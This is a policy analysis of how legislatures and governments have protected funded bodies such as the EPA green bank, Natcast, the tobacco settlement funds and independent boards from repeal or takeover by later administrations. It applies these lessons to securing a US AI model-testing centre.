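The largest recent American attempt was Section 60103 of the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which gave EPA $27 billion for a Greenhouse Gas Reduction Fund, often called the "green bank". EPA had to commit the money by 30 September 2024. It awarded $20 billion to eight nonprofits to finance clean energy projects, according to Columbia Law School's *A Big Win in Few Words*. The largest award, $6.97 billion, went to Climate United Fund.

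Grant recipients normally spend money and then claim it from the agency. EPA instead paid in advance, under an arrangement described in the trial judge's opinion in *Climate United Fund v. Citibank, N.A.* (FindLaw). Each nonprofit had its own account at Citibank, and the bank had to pay out when the nonprofit asked, unless EPA sent a notice taking "exclusive control" of the account. EPA could end a grant only if the nonprofit seriously failed to perform, if it had misrepresented its eligibility, or if there was credible evidence of fraud or a similar offence, so a new administration could not end one just because its priorities were different.

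The weak point was Citibank, which held the accounts as the Treasury's financial agent. In mid-February 2025 the FBI sent Citibank a letter "recommending" a freeze, and the bank stopped paying out the money. The Treasury later told it to keep holding the funds. Lee Zeldin, the new head of EPA, announced that his agency had located billions of dollars' worth of "gold bars" at an outside bank. On 11 March, the day before a court hearing on the freeze, EPA ended the grants, citing concerns about fraud and "misalignment with the Agency's priorities".

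Judge Tanya Chutkan asked for evidence of fraud and EPA did not provide any, according to Phillis (2026), in *Trump wants the Supreme Court to let his EPA cancel billions*. On 15 April she issued a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. It barred EPA from ending the grants and required Citibank to resume payments. The next day the appeals court suspended the payment requirement. It has since extended that suspension, so the money is still frozen, according to the case record in Climate Litigation Database's *Climate United Fund v. Citibank, N.A*.

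In September 2025 a three-judge appeals panel voted two to one to throw out Chutkan's whole order. Judge Neomi Rao wrote that most of the nonprofits' claims were essentially contract claims, which under the Tucker Act belong in the Court of Federal Claims. That court can award money but can't order an agency to restore a programme. Rao also found that EPA had done what Congress required when it made the grants, and that ending them afterwards was part of the executive's job of managing public money. Judge Cornelia Pillard dissented, arguing that the majority had not dealt with what the government had actually done. In December the full court set aside the panel's ruling and took the case itself.

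By then, the reconciliation act of July 2025 had repealed section 60103 and rescinded the fund's "unobligated balances". The nonprofits argued that EPA had already obligated their $20 billion, so Congress had taken back little more than the agency's small administrative budget. The government replied that EPA could not violate a law that had been repealed.

It also argued, more ambitiously, that EPA's terminations in March had turned the unspent grants back into unobligated money, which the repeal then cancelled (Chemnick and Guillén, 2026, *Biden's flagship 'green bank' program may soon be back*). If courts accepted that, an agency could end any grant it disliked and a simple majority in Congress could then take back the money. David Super, a law professor at Georgetown, doubted that even the Supreme Court's conservative justices would read this into a law that does not clearly state it.

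### How the judges divided

On 4 August 2026 the full D.C. Circuit upheld Chutkan's order in *Climate United Fund v. Citibank, N.A.* (2026), a ruling just over a page long. The ten judges split three ways.

| Judges | The bar on ending the grants | The rest of the order, including payments |
|---|---|---|
| Pillard, Wilkins, Childs, Pan, Garcia | Keep | Keep |
| Millett | Keep | Drop most of it |
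| Srinivasan, Katsas, Rao, Walker | Drop | Drop |

The bar on ending the grants survived by six votes to four. The judges tied on the rest, so the lower court's order stayed in place.

The six judges agreed that EPA had probably broken section 60103 by trying to end the grants and take back the money "based solely on a policy disagreement" with that section. Millett differed from the other five because the repeal had taken away EPA's money for administering the grants, and she doubted that a court could make the agency use other funds for that purpose. Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan would have voted to keep the bar if Congress had not repealed the section.

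The repeal badly damaged the nonprofits' case without explicitly touching the $20 billion. It deprived them of a seventh vote on the grants themselves and of their majority on the payments. It also weakened their answer to the Tucker Act, because an ordinary federal judge can order EPA to stop violating a statute, but if the nonprofits can claim only a breach of the grant agreement, they may have to go to the claims court and ask for damages, much as the nuclear utilities did over their waste.

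On 2 November, EPA and Citibank separately asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling, according to the Climate Litigation Database. Johansson (2026) reported in *EPA climate grants* that by 3 December the justices had neither accepted nor refused the case. Payments remain frozen until the Court is done with it. If the justices refuse the case, the nonprofits could regain access to their money. If they agree to hear it, Chemnick and Guillén expect a wait of a year or more. The Court has sided with the administration in earlier disputes over cancelled grants.

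Paying in advance has kept EPA from getting the money back, whereas the Corporation for Public Broadcasting lost its advance appropriation. But by August, roughly $17 billion had sat idle for a year and a half, and the nonprofits had cut staff and shelved deals. According to Chutkan's opinion, Climate United had already deferred some employees' pay within weeks of the freeze. A testing body that depends on scarce specialists could win a similar case after losing everyone who could run its tests.

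The nonprofits' money was safest once they had withdrawn it. In October 2026 the appeals court confirmed that its suspension did not apply to funds that one of them, the Coalition for Green Capital, had withdrawn before the suspension began.

### Natcast

The Commerce Department made the second American attempt, with money paid through NIST, the US centre's parent agency. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $11 billion for research on advanced chips, and Congress told the department to establish a National Semiconductor Technology Center. Commerce decided that an independent nonprofit, which became Natcast, should run it. Officials announced the plan in April 2023, picked a committee to choose the nonprofit's first trustees, and wrote a 250-page guidebook on how to set it up.

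Natcast was independent partly to keep long-term research away from "the vagaries of annual government funding", according to a former member of the Department of Commerce's industry advisory committee quoted in *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans* (Zhang, 2025). Natcast received awards totalling $7.4 billion. It signed a long-term agreement with the department, which the department valued at up to $6.3 billion, on 16 January 2025, four days before President Trump took office.

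Natcast had strong contractual protection. Its agreement was to run for ten years, required payments every year and whenever Natcast met certain milestones, and limited the government's right to terminate. Seven months into the agreement, on 25 August, Lutnick (2025) declared it void from the start in *Natcast CEO Letter*, along with every other agreement between Natcast and the department. He relied on the Government Corporation Control Act, which lets an agency create a corporation "to act as an agency" only if a law specifically authorises it. The CHIPS Act called for a centre but did not mention a corporation to run it.

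A week later, the Justice Department published its opinion, which concluded that Commerce had exercised "undue control" over the private people who set up Natcast, so using them did not get around the Act. The department had informally told the Biden administration that the plan was legal, but now called that advice mistaken. The opinion is not a court ruling, but Commerce could stop paying without one.

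Natcast laid off all its employees and stopped work in September 2025. According to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026), Commerce recovered most of what it had paid out, but $64.1 million had gone to third parties for expenses such as leases, and at least two years of planning were lost in the change. Commerce has since awarded the research money to companies in return for shares in them. GAO found that the department still had no detailed plan for the centre Congress told it to establish.

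The legal argument against Natcast is stronger than its timing suggests. If an agency could create a nonprofit, choose who picks its board and give it billions, it could put almost any programme out of a successor's reach without asking Congress. But the Biden officials kept close control of Natcast, partly because they were giving it so much public money. One former trustee complained to Zhang that the department could veto all its programmes. Such control would reassure an auditor, but it also let the next government argue that Natcast was really an agency.

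### Canada's foundations

Canada used this approach on a larger scale and in calmer conditions. From 1997 its Liberal government paid large sums in advance to independent foundations, starting with C$800 million for the Canada Foundation for Innovation, which pays for research equipment. In 1998 it gave C$2.5 billion to the Canada Millennium Scholarship Foundation, which had ten years to spend it on student aid. The government was running surpluses and could record each transfer as that year's spending, even if students or laboratories would not receive the money for years.

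Auditor General Sheila Fraser objected in her April 2002 report, in a chapter titled *Placing the Public's Money Beyond Parliament's Reach*. She accepted that the foundations might do good work, but said that ministers had few ways to step in if something went wrong, Parliament received too little information, and her office could not audit most of the foundations. When she returned to the subject in 2005, the government had transferred about C$9 billion, and most of it was still in the foundations' accounts. Parliament extended her powers that year so she could examine the larger foundations.

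The Conservatives won power in 2006 and left the scholarship money with the foundation. In 2008 they announced that they would not renew it and would run student grants through the government instead. The foundation closed after spending its endowment. The money had survived the change of government, as the founders intended, but the foundation's ten-year limit let the new government end it without a dispute over its assets.

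The case is weaker evidence of how this kind of funding would fare against a determined opponent, because the Conservatives also wanted to help students and kept funding the Canada Foundation for Innovation. Nobody in Ottawa called the foundations criminal, as Zeldin did with the green bank.

### What kept the money out of reach

Both American programmes had contracts that limited termination, but in December 2026 the green bank still held its money and Natcast had closed. The main difference was that Congress had told EPA to make grants to nonprofits but had not told Commerce to create one. The green bank's nonprofits could therefore defend their grants with a statute, and Commerce could challenge Natcast's right to exist. The green bank's money was also already in the recipients' accounts, while Natcast depended on Commerce for future payments.

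AI funding faces the same risk. The US centre still has no authorising law, so if Commerce set up a nonprofit to test models and gave it ten years of funding in advance, a later secretary could challenge it on much the same grounds as in the Natcast letter.

Congress could avoid this by authorising the foundation by name and paying the whole endowment to it outright. The foundation should keep the money at a bank that takes instructions only from its trustees. The law could also provide that a later repeal does not affect money already paid or the duties attached to it. A future Congress could override that provision, but it would have to do so openly, and the foundation could then argue that the government was taking private property without compensation. The endowment should also pay for its own oversight. Millett's objection arose because EPA needed a separate budget to supervise the grants,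 and the repeal removed that budget.

The trustees have to give up some independence in exchange for the endowment. Fraser's criticism is a reason to require outside audits, published accounts and a way to remove trustees who misuse the money. A court should hold the power to remove them, because a minister who could remove trustees at will could take over the endowment without touching its money. The trustees would also need some freedom to change what they test, like the US centre with its testing threshold.

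Timing also matters, although signing earlier would not have saved Natcast, whose first award agreements dated from November 2023. A payment in the last week of an administration looks like an attempt to deny voters their choice. Lutnick used this to his advantage, complaining that the agreement tried to "tie future administrations' hands", which is a fair description of what an endowment does. Bob Wagman, who heads the bar association of the claims court, defended such commitments, telling Phillis he would hate to think that "the only programs that could be supported have a ...".

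A government that endows a body in its first year has time to choose trustees from both parties, let auditors check the early spending and answer accusations while it still holds office. But that is also when it has the least reason to endow one, because it expects to control the annual budget for several more years. EPA opened its competitions in mid-2023 and announced the winners in April 2024, so the nonprofits had less than a year to start spending before the freeze.

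## Laws and constitutional clauses that make repeal harder

An endowment depends on the law that authorises it, so its founders have a reason to make that law hard to repeal, which lawyers call *entrenchment*. In Britain and the United States, one legislature generally cannot bind the next. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, wrote that Acts limiting the power of later parliaments "bind not". The US Supreme Court repeated the rule for Congress in 2012.

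*Fletcher v. Peck* (1810) set an early limit on a legislature's power to undo what its predecessor did. In 1795 speculators bribed members of Georgia's legislature to sell them some 35 million acres cheaply. Voters threw the members out, and the new legislature cancelled the sale. Chief Justice John Marshall agreed that a legislature may repeal any general law its predecessor passed. But he held that Georgia could not take the land back from people who had since bought it in good faith, because the sale was a contract. The nuclear utilities won damages because they also had contracts with the government.

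Congress has tried to restrict repeal anyway. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created a board to hold down the cost of Medicare. Under the Act, Congress could abolish the board only through a resolution introduced by 1 February 2017, with three-fifths of each chamber in favour. A year after that deadline, Congress abolished the board in an ordinary budget law, with 240 votes in the House, 21 short of three-fifths of its 435 members. In Britain in 2019, the government failed three times to get the two-thirds vote that a 2011 Act required for an early election. Parliament then called the election through a one-off law passed by simple majority.

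In *Legislative Entrenchment: A Reappraisal* (2002), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue against the rule that a legislature cannot bind its successors. They say a legislature should be free to pass, for instance, a law that only a two-thirds vote can repeal, and that courts should enforce it. The Constitution does not expressly forbid this, and they find little reasoning behind the precedents that do. They also point out that legislatures already bind their successors with debt, treaties and long contracts. If taxpayers in 2050 must repay a bond that Congress authorised today, it is hard to explain why a law could not bind them too.

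The law professors John Roberts (not the chief justice) and Erwin Chemerinsky argued in 2003 that the US Constitution lists the decisions that need more than a simple majority, such as approving treaties, and leaves the rest to majorities. They also worried that a majority expecting to lose the next election would lock in its whole programme. Courts have kept the traditional rule that one legislature cannot bind a later one, so an AI safety fund should not rely on a clause that forbids repeal.

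### Five levels of protection

A drafter can still influence who has to agree to a repeal and how long it takes.

| Form | Who can undo it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order or departmental decision | The president or a minister, in a day | Everything |
| Ordinary statute | The legislature, in the US usually with 60 senators | Starving the body of money or staff |
| Statute with a timed bar on closure | The legislature, at any time | The same |
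| Voter-approved law | Voters, or the legislature within limits the law sets | Diverting money until someone sues |
| Constitutional clause | Voters, often by more than a simple majority | Doing the minimum the clause requires |

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI was the easiest kind of measure to repeal, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The US AI Safety Institute survived because it was part of NIST, but it had no statute of its own, so the Commerce Department could change its name and mission with a press release.

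### Australia's two climate bodies

Australia allows a comparison between a body created without legislation and one created by an Act of Parliament. In 2011 Julia Gillard's Labor government set up the Climate Commission, a panel to explain climate science to the public, without legislation. In 2012 Parliament passed an Act creating the Clean Energy Finance Corporation, which lends to renewable energy and efficiency projects. The Act gave it A$10 billion in five annual instalments, with no further vote needed. Tony Abbott's conservative coalition promised to abolish the corporation and won the September 2013 election comfortably.

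Australia's new government closed the Climate Commission the day after ministers took office. Ministers also wanted the Clean Energy Finance Corporation to stop lending, but its Act still required it to invest, so it kept lending. The lower house passed a bill to abolish the corporation, but the Senate rejected it in December 2013 and again in June 2014.

The Act gave the corporation time and forced a vote on its future, but politics decided whether it survived. The Senate that took its seats in July 2014 repealed Labor's carbon price within weeks. It kept the corporation largely because the government needed the votes of a small party, led by the mining businessman Clive Palmer, that had promised to keep it.

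The government then tried to redirect the corporation (route 8). In 2015 ministers raised its target return, which made cheap loans harder to justify, and drafted an instruction to stop it from investing in wind farms and small-scale solar. The Act barred ministers from ordering or blocking particular investments, so they could only give general directions. Abbott's successor, Malcolm Turnbull, softened the instruction and dropped the plan to abolish the corporation. When Labor returned in 2022, it gave the corporation more than A$20 billion in new money.

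An American equivalent would be fairly safe from outright repeal. Congress can use reconciliation to cut a programme's funding, but the Byrd rule makes it hard to use against a law that only sets up an office. A hostile majority with fewer than 60 senators would therefore probably leave the US centre's law in place and stop funding the centre.

### Britain's ten-year bar

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British body that funds high-risk research, including a £59 million programme on mathematical safety guarantees for AI systems. The 2022 Act that created it lets ministers dissolve it by regulation, which is a quick procedure, but bars them from doing so for the first ten years. The Labour government elected in 2024 has kept ARIA and never seriously threatened to close it, so the ten-year restriction is untested.

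The ten-year bar on dissolving the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) restrains only ministers. Parliament could repeal the ARIA Act at any time by simple majority, and ministers could shrink the government grants the agency depends on. The Act would have protected ARIA more strongly if it had given ministers no power to dissolve it, because closing it would then always have required a new Act. The bar's main value is probably as a public promise. It lets researchers plan long projects, and a minister who wanted to close the agency early would have to explain to Parliament why ten years had been too long.

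### The tobacco settlement

The best comparison of legal protections comes from the tobacco settlements, because dozens of American states received the same kind of money at about the same time. In November 1998, the largest cigarette makers agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years to settle lawsuits over the cost of treating smokers. Florida, Minnesota, Mississippi and Texas had already settled separately for about $40 billion.

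The tobacco settlement did not require the states to spend their payments on preventing smoking. GAO found that, from fiscal 2000 to 2005, the 46 states put about 30% of the money into health care, 23% into budget shortfalls and 3.5% into tobacco control. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group, calculated that in fiscal 2024 all the states collected about $26 billion from the settlements and tobacco taxes and budgeted $729 million, less than 3%, for prevention. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends about $3.3 billion.

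To protect some of its early tobacco settlement payments, Minnesota's legislature put them into endowments for prevention and medical education, which together held about $1 billion by 2003. That year the state faced a deficit of more than $4 billion, and the legislature spent the endowments. The state's anti-smoking campaign for teenagers ended that July. Within six months, the share of Minnesota teenagers open to taking up smoking rose from 43% to 53%, according to a survey the CDC published.

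Under a court order, the settlement also sent $202 million to an independent nonprofit that helped smokers quit. The legislature did not own that money, and the nonprofit lasted into the early 2020s, close to its planned 25 years. Both funds came from the same lawsuit and faced the same deficit, so the difference in ownership most likely explains their different fates.

Florida's tobacco prevention program began with a successful campaign aimed at teenagers and a budget of about $70 million a year. By 2003 the legislature had cut the budget to about $1 million. Health groups then gathered signatures for a constitutional amendment, and 61% of voters approved it in November 2006. The legislature must now spend an amount on prevention each year equal to 15% of what tobacco companies paid the state in 2005, adjusted for inflation. A third of the money must go to advertising. The first year's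 budget under the amendment was about $57 million, and the annual budget had passed $70 million by the early 2020s.

Florida's legislature still has to appropriate the money, but a budget without it would be unconstitutional. Repealing the clause would take 60% of the vote, because a separate amendment, approved the same day as the clause with 58%, raised the threshold. The drawback of the formula is that the legislature has had little reason to exceed the constitutional minimum, although the CDC recommends that Florida spend about $194 million a year on tobacco control.

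Proposition 99, which California voters passed in 1988, added 25 cents to the tax on a pack of cigarettes and reserved 20% of the revenue for health education and 5% for research. The legislature could amend it only by a four-fifths vote, and only in ways consistent with its purposes. In the early 1990s Governor Pete Wilson and the legislature moved much of the education and research money into medical care for poor people, a popular cause that was short of funds. Health groups sued, and the courts had ruled against the diversions by the end of 1996, but by then prevention had lost several years of funding. Private groups could enforce Proposition 99 in court, a right that American aid organisations may not have under the Impoundment Control Act.

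### California's stem cell agency

California voters used the same method in 2004 in response to President George W. Bush's limits on federal funding for embryonic stem cell research. Proposition 71 authorized $3 billion in state bonds and created a new agency, the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine. The legislature could not amend the law for about three years, and after that could do so only with a 70% vote in each chamber and the governor's signature.

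Opponents sued, and the state could not sell the bonds until the lawsuits failed in 2007. The agency made its first grants with a $150 million state loan and money from philanthropists, who bought notes that the state would repay only if it won in court. Any AI body funded by bonds or a new tax should expect a similar wait.

The 70% rule also made the agency's faults harder to fix. Representatives of universities and research institutes that competed for its grants held many of the 29 seats on its board. In 2012 the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body the agency had paid to review it, recommended a more independent board. The legislature would have needed a 70% vote to impose one, and the board only barred those members from voting on grants. By then the original reason for the agency had weakened, because President Obama had lifted most of the federal restrictions in 2009. Voters still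 gave it another $5.5 billion in 2020, with 51% in favour.

A California initiative could pay for tests of AI models in much the same way. Federal law might override state rules for developers, but the federal government would have a harder time stopping a state from spending its own money to test models that developers volunteer. New York has no comparable initiative process, so its legislature can repeal the RAISE Act like any other law.

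### The bills to put the US centre into law

Congress could make the US centre harder to abolish by passing a law specifically for it. Three House texts from 2026 would do this: the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), or H.R. 9363; the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), or H.R. 8516; and a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored or co-sponsored all three.

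| | AI Security and Innovation Act | H.R. 8516 | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised per year | $20 million, 2027–2032 | $10 million, 2027 only | $100 million, 2027–2029 |
| Fees from industry | None | None | Optional |
| Testing of models | Required, no minimum number | Optional | Required, no minimum number |
| Publishing test results | Optional | No specific duty | Only summaries of outside audits |
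| Ends after enactment | 5 years | 6 years | 3 years |
| Progress | Passed committee, June 2026 | Referred to seven committees | Published for discussion, June 2026 |

All three would stop a commerce secretary from abolishing the centre, at least until the end date. Each amount is only an authorisation, so Congress could still provide less. The smallest would keep the centre's funding at roughly its current level, and even $20 million would not cover the Institute for Progress's minimal programme.

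H.R. 8516, by Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu, offers the weakest funding protection of these bills, since the centre would exist only "subject to the availability of appropriations". However, it has the strongest provisions on the centre's purpose, which would include measuring the "safety" of AI systems, a word dropped from the centre's name in 2025. The director would also have to support research on safety risks. The bill would extend NIST's scientific integrity rules to the centre and give staff and the public a way to report violations anonymously, which could help if officials buried a test result.

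Under the AI Security and Innovation Act, the director would have to measure risks to national and economic security and evaluate both American and foreign models. The director "may" publish the results, so the reported 2026 order to stop publishing would still have been legal. Companies' information would stay confidential unless they agreed to release it, and no government could use it to regulate them. Those terms should make developers more willing to volunteer their models, but they would also keep the public uninformed. The commerce secretary, acting through the head of NIST, would choose the director, and the bill would not protect the director from removal.

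The Great American AI Act draft, by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would give the centre much more to do. The centre would license private auditors to check large developers and receive reports of serious incidents. The draft also has the best financial protection of the three. The director could charge large developers and the auditors up to the full cost of the work and spend the fees "without further appropriation", so on paper the centre could run without an annual vote. But the director only "may" charge fees, so a hostile director could charge nothing, much as Vought tried to avoid drawing money from the Fed.

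The same draft would override, for three years, state laws aimed at the development of AI models, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. It would probably suspend much of New York's RAISE Act, and perhaps the levy too. The federal centre and the override would expire together, so if a hostile government let the centre lapse, the states would regain their powers. That gives developers who want a single national rule a reason to support renewing the centre.

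Putting the centre into law under any of these texts would also give it an expiry date, which it does not have now. A hostile Congress could then end its legal basis by doing nothing (route 2).

The AI Security and Innovation Act has gone furthest. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, a week after its introduction. According to the committee, members added a duty to follow trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat, withdrew an amendment on appropriations and the repayment of loans. In his *Opening Statement*, the Republican chairman, Brian Babin, suggested the centre might need even more money than the amendments proposed, but he did not want the figure to endanger the bill.

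The Senate's own bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors. It would require NIST to set up the centre within 90 days. The centre's stated mission is to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices.

None of these bills was law by early December. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats asked the Speaker in September to postpone a several-week recess until the House had passed AI safeguards. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 dies, and its sponsors must start again.

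The defence authorisation act, one of the few bills that Congress passes every year, may be a better vehicle. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 version. The National Security Agency's AI Security Center got its legal basis that way, according to Lawfare. A short clause for the US centre could be added to the act too, though it would probably have to leave out the fees, the audits and the override of state laws.

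### The democratic objection

All these devices face the objection that voters chose the new government and it should be able to govern. The objection has force for AI, because the 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI and Trump won. Abbott had likewise campaigned on closing the Clean Energy Finance Corporation. Thomas Jefferson took the principle further, writing to James Madison in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living and proposing that every law lapse after 19 years.

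But elections fill more than one office. Australians also elected the senators who saved the corporation, and a US president's supporters may vote for a Congress that disagrees with him. If closing a body requires a new law, the government has to win over the other representatives voters elected. This argument justifies protecting a body by ordinary statute, but it gives much less support to a clause that no current majority can change.

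Tobacco bonds strengthen Posner and Vermeule's argument about debt. By 2005, states had raised about $16 billion by selling bonds backed by their future tobacco payments, which cost later legislatures that income for decades. A rule that permits this but forbids protecting a prevention programme favours governments that borrow over governments that save. The bonds show that binding successors is common, but not that it is desirable, since Georgia's corrupt land sale also bound later legislatures.

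The best argument for making an AI testing body hard to abolish is that it finds out what models can do and leaves the government to decide how to respond. A new government can ignore the results, cancel every rule based on them and tell voters why. If it closes the testing body, voters lose some of the evidence they need to judge those decisions. The argument covers testing and publishing the results, but it would not justify locking in licensing rules, spending on one favoured research programme or a ban on certain models, because elections are supposed to settle those policies.

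The case for legal protection also depends on a programme's cost. A government can close a testing team in a week, but rebuilding it may take years. If the minimal programme turned out to be useless, protecting it through a four-year presidential term would waste $104 million. That is a modest sum to risk to guard against losing the only public source of test results, but protection would be much harder to justify for a programme costing several billion dollars a year.

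These replies support protecting a law from repeal, within limits. John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport, in *Symmetric Entrenchment* (2003), argue that a law should be hard to repeal only if it was equally hard to enact. The green bank would fail this test because it became law without a single Republican vote, and Natcast's long agreement would fail because it had no vote of its own. A law for the US centre backed by 60 or more senators would meet it. The protection should also end, or come up for a new vote, soon after a hostile government could have served one full term.

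Which provisions a law protects matters as much as how strongly it protects them. Florida's voters fixed an amount of money and a purpose, and let the state run the programme. California's voters also fixed the make-up of a board, which the legislature could not easily correct when reviewers found conflicts of interest. For an AI body, the protected provisions could be a minimum budget and the testing and publishing duties that should come with a permanent appropriation, with its organisation and methods left to ordinary law.

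## Independent boards

A law can fix a testing body's budget and list its duties, but someone still has to choose which models to test first, which outside laboratories get contracts and how bluntly to write up the results. An *independent board* makes these choices under rules meant to stop the government of the day from picking all its members at once or sacking them for disagreeing. The US centre has no such board between it and the White House, which has reportedly asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

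Appointment matters most. A president who names every member will eventually get a sympathetic board, so founders often require Senate approval or share out the seats among several officials. Staggered terms control how long "eventually" takes. If a board has an odd number of seats and one term ends each year, then:

years until a new president has named a majority = (number of seats + 1) ÷ 2

If one term ends each year, a president who waits for vacancies needs three years to appoint a majority of a five-member board and four years for a seven-member board. The Federal Reserve's board has seven members on 14-year terms, one of which ends every two years, so appointing a majority may take eight years, though early resignations shorten the wait.

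A party-balance rule caps the seats one party may hold. At the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, the cap is three of five. *Removal protection* lets the president dismiss a member only for stated causes, such as neglect of duty. A board also needs control of its own budget and staff, because a hostile department that controlled them could keep the board from getting anything done.

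### The Supreme Court's rulings of 29 June 2026

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, telling them only that their service did not fit his administration's priorities. The FTC's statute allowed dismissal for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and the Supreme Court had upheld that clause in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Court sided with Trump 6–3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

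Chief Justice John Roberts started from the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to one president. The president needs officers to help him carry out the laws. If he can't dismiss them, Roberts argued, he can't answer for what they do, and voters don't know whom to blame. The first Congress had accepted in 1789 that presidents could dismiss department heads, and a 1926 ruling about a postmaster had confirmed it. The 1935 ruling avoided this conclusion on the grounds that the FTC exercised "no part of the executive power". Roberts thought that description almost fictional, since the FTC writes binding rules, decides cases itself and sues companies.

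Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with Justices Kagan and Jackson, replied that the Constitution doesn't mention dismissal, that the founding generation disagreed about it, and that Congress had built dozens of agencies on the 1935 ruling. She also pointed out that presidents already choose the FTC's chair and influence its budget. Her most useful argument for anyone designing a board is that the other safeguards depend on removal protection. A president can get around a party-balance rule "simply by firing all Commissioners of the opposite party", and can cut long terms short the same way. Only Republicans now sit on the FTC, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

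On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted five to four to let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, stay in office while she fights her dismissal over alleged mortgage fraud, which she denies. Roberts, who also wrote this opinion, reasoned that early Congresses had set up the First and Second Banks of the United States to manage the currency free of presidential control, and that the Federal Reserve follows in that tradition. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the president can still dismiss a governor for cause, but must first give her notice and a chance to respond. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in dissent, saw "serious tension" with *Slaughter*. Her point is hard to dispute, because the Federal Reserve also writes rules for banks and punishes those that break them.

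Congress could not protect an AI regulator by placing it inside the Federal Reserve, because the Court said that Congress may not give the Fed regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy", as Jones Day's *SCOTUS* notes. The Congressional Research Service suggests that judges may look for founding-era parallels when other bodies ask for an exception. AI testing has no good parallel. The closest is probably the setting of weights and measures, which the Constitution assigns to Congress, but early Congresses never gave that job to an independent office.

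### What the rulings leave open

Roberts declined to define executive power. He wrote that an agency exercises it when it executes "a congressional mandate against private parties", but acknowledged that offices whose powers are "of an investigative and informative nature" may be different. The Chemical Safety Board's work closely resembles that of such offices, since it investigates industrial accidents and can only recommend changes. The dissent nevertheless lists it among the agencies whose members could lose their protection. If the courts let the board's members keep that protection, AI incident investigators could probably have it too.

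The Court also did not decide whether Congress can limit the dismissal of officials appointed by a department head, such as the US centre's director. Older rulings allow this for some of them, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says that *Slaughter* may have called those rulings into question. Adding removal protection to one of the bills for the centre would do no harm, but the rest of the design should not depend on it.

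Congress can still regulate how a board acts. The Congressional Research Service suggests quorum rules, which require a minimum number of members, and voting rules that require more than a bare majority. Suppose a board has three members from the president's party and two from the other, and needs four votes to act. If the president dismisses the two, the remaining three can do nothing. This would restrain a president who wanted to use a regulator against his enemies, but it would also let a president who wanted to stop a testing body paralyse it by dismissing two members. Staff at an AI testing board should therefore carry on with the last programme the board approved until a full board votes to change it.

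### Three boards under pressure

These American boards all took the legal form of a nonprofit corporation, but Congress gave them very different protection.

| | Legal Services Corporation | Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Pays for lawyers for poor people | Inspects audits of listed companies | Pays for studies that compare medical treatments |
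| Who appoints | President, with Senate approval | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Head of GAO, for nearly all seats |
| Seats and terms | 11, three years | 5, five years | About 20, six years |
| Who can dismiss | Fellow directors, for stated causes | SEC, at will since 2010 | The law does not say |
| Money | Annual appropriation | Fees on listed companies and brokers | Fee on health plans, plus fixed Treasury payments |

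President Reagan took over the Legal Services Corporation without dismissing anyone. He wanted to abolish it in 1981, but Congress only cut its budget by 25%, to $241 million, according to a history by the legal aid group NJEJLA. On 30 December he filled six seats whose holders' terms had run out, using *recess appointments*, which a president can make without a Senate vote while the Senate is away. The new board met by telephone the next day. Opponents sued, and the administration argued, in a brief kept at the Reagan Library, that Congress had meant the president to have this power over the corporation. Roberts (1983), a White House lawyer who is now chief justice, later advised that four more recess appointees raised no problem under the law on officials' pay.

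By March 1984 Reagan had made 31 selections that the Senate had not confirmed, according to the Texas Observer (1984). The regional offices had their files taken to Washington in raids and were still working without them nine months later. In 1987 the corporation's own chairman proposed abolishing it. Yet the hostile directors achieved less than they wanted. According to Legal Aid History's *1982-85*, they "curtailed and harassed" the national centres that supported local legal aid lawyers, but the network remained in place through 1985. Congress helped by using its spending laws to limit how far an unconfirmed board could cut existing grantees.

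The corporation still exists and received $560 million in 2023. That is about half its 1981 budget after inflation, so the budget cuts did more lasting damage than the appointees. Since a 2014 Supreme Court ruling, the Senate can usually block recess appointments by holding token sessions. A drafter should still let members whose terms have ended keep their seats until the Senate confirms a successor. The corporation's directors lost their seats to people the Senate never approved.

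The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board has secure funding, but its members can be dismissed easily. Congress created the board in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Its members originally had removal protection, and the SEC commissioners who could dismiss them were assumed to have it too. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that these two layers of protection left the president with too little control over the board. It struck down the members' protection but allowed the board to keep operating. The SEC has since used its power to dismiss members under presidents of both parties, replacing the whole board at the end of 2017 and removing its chairman in 2021.

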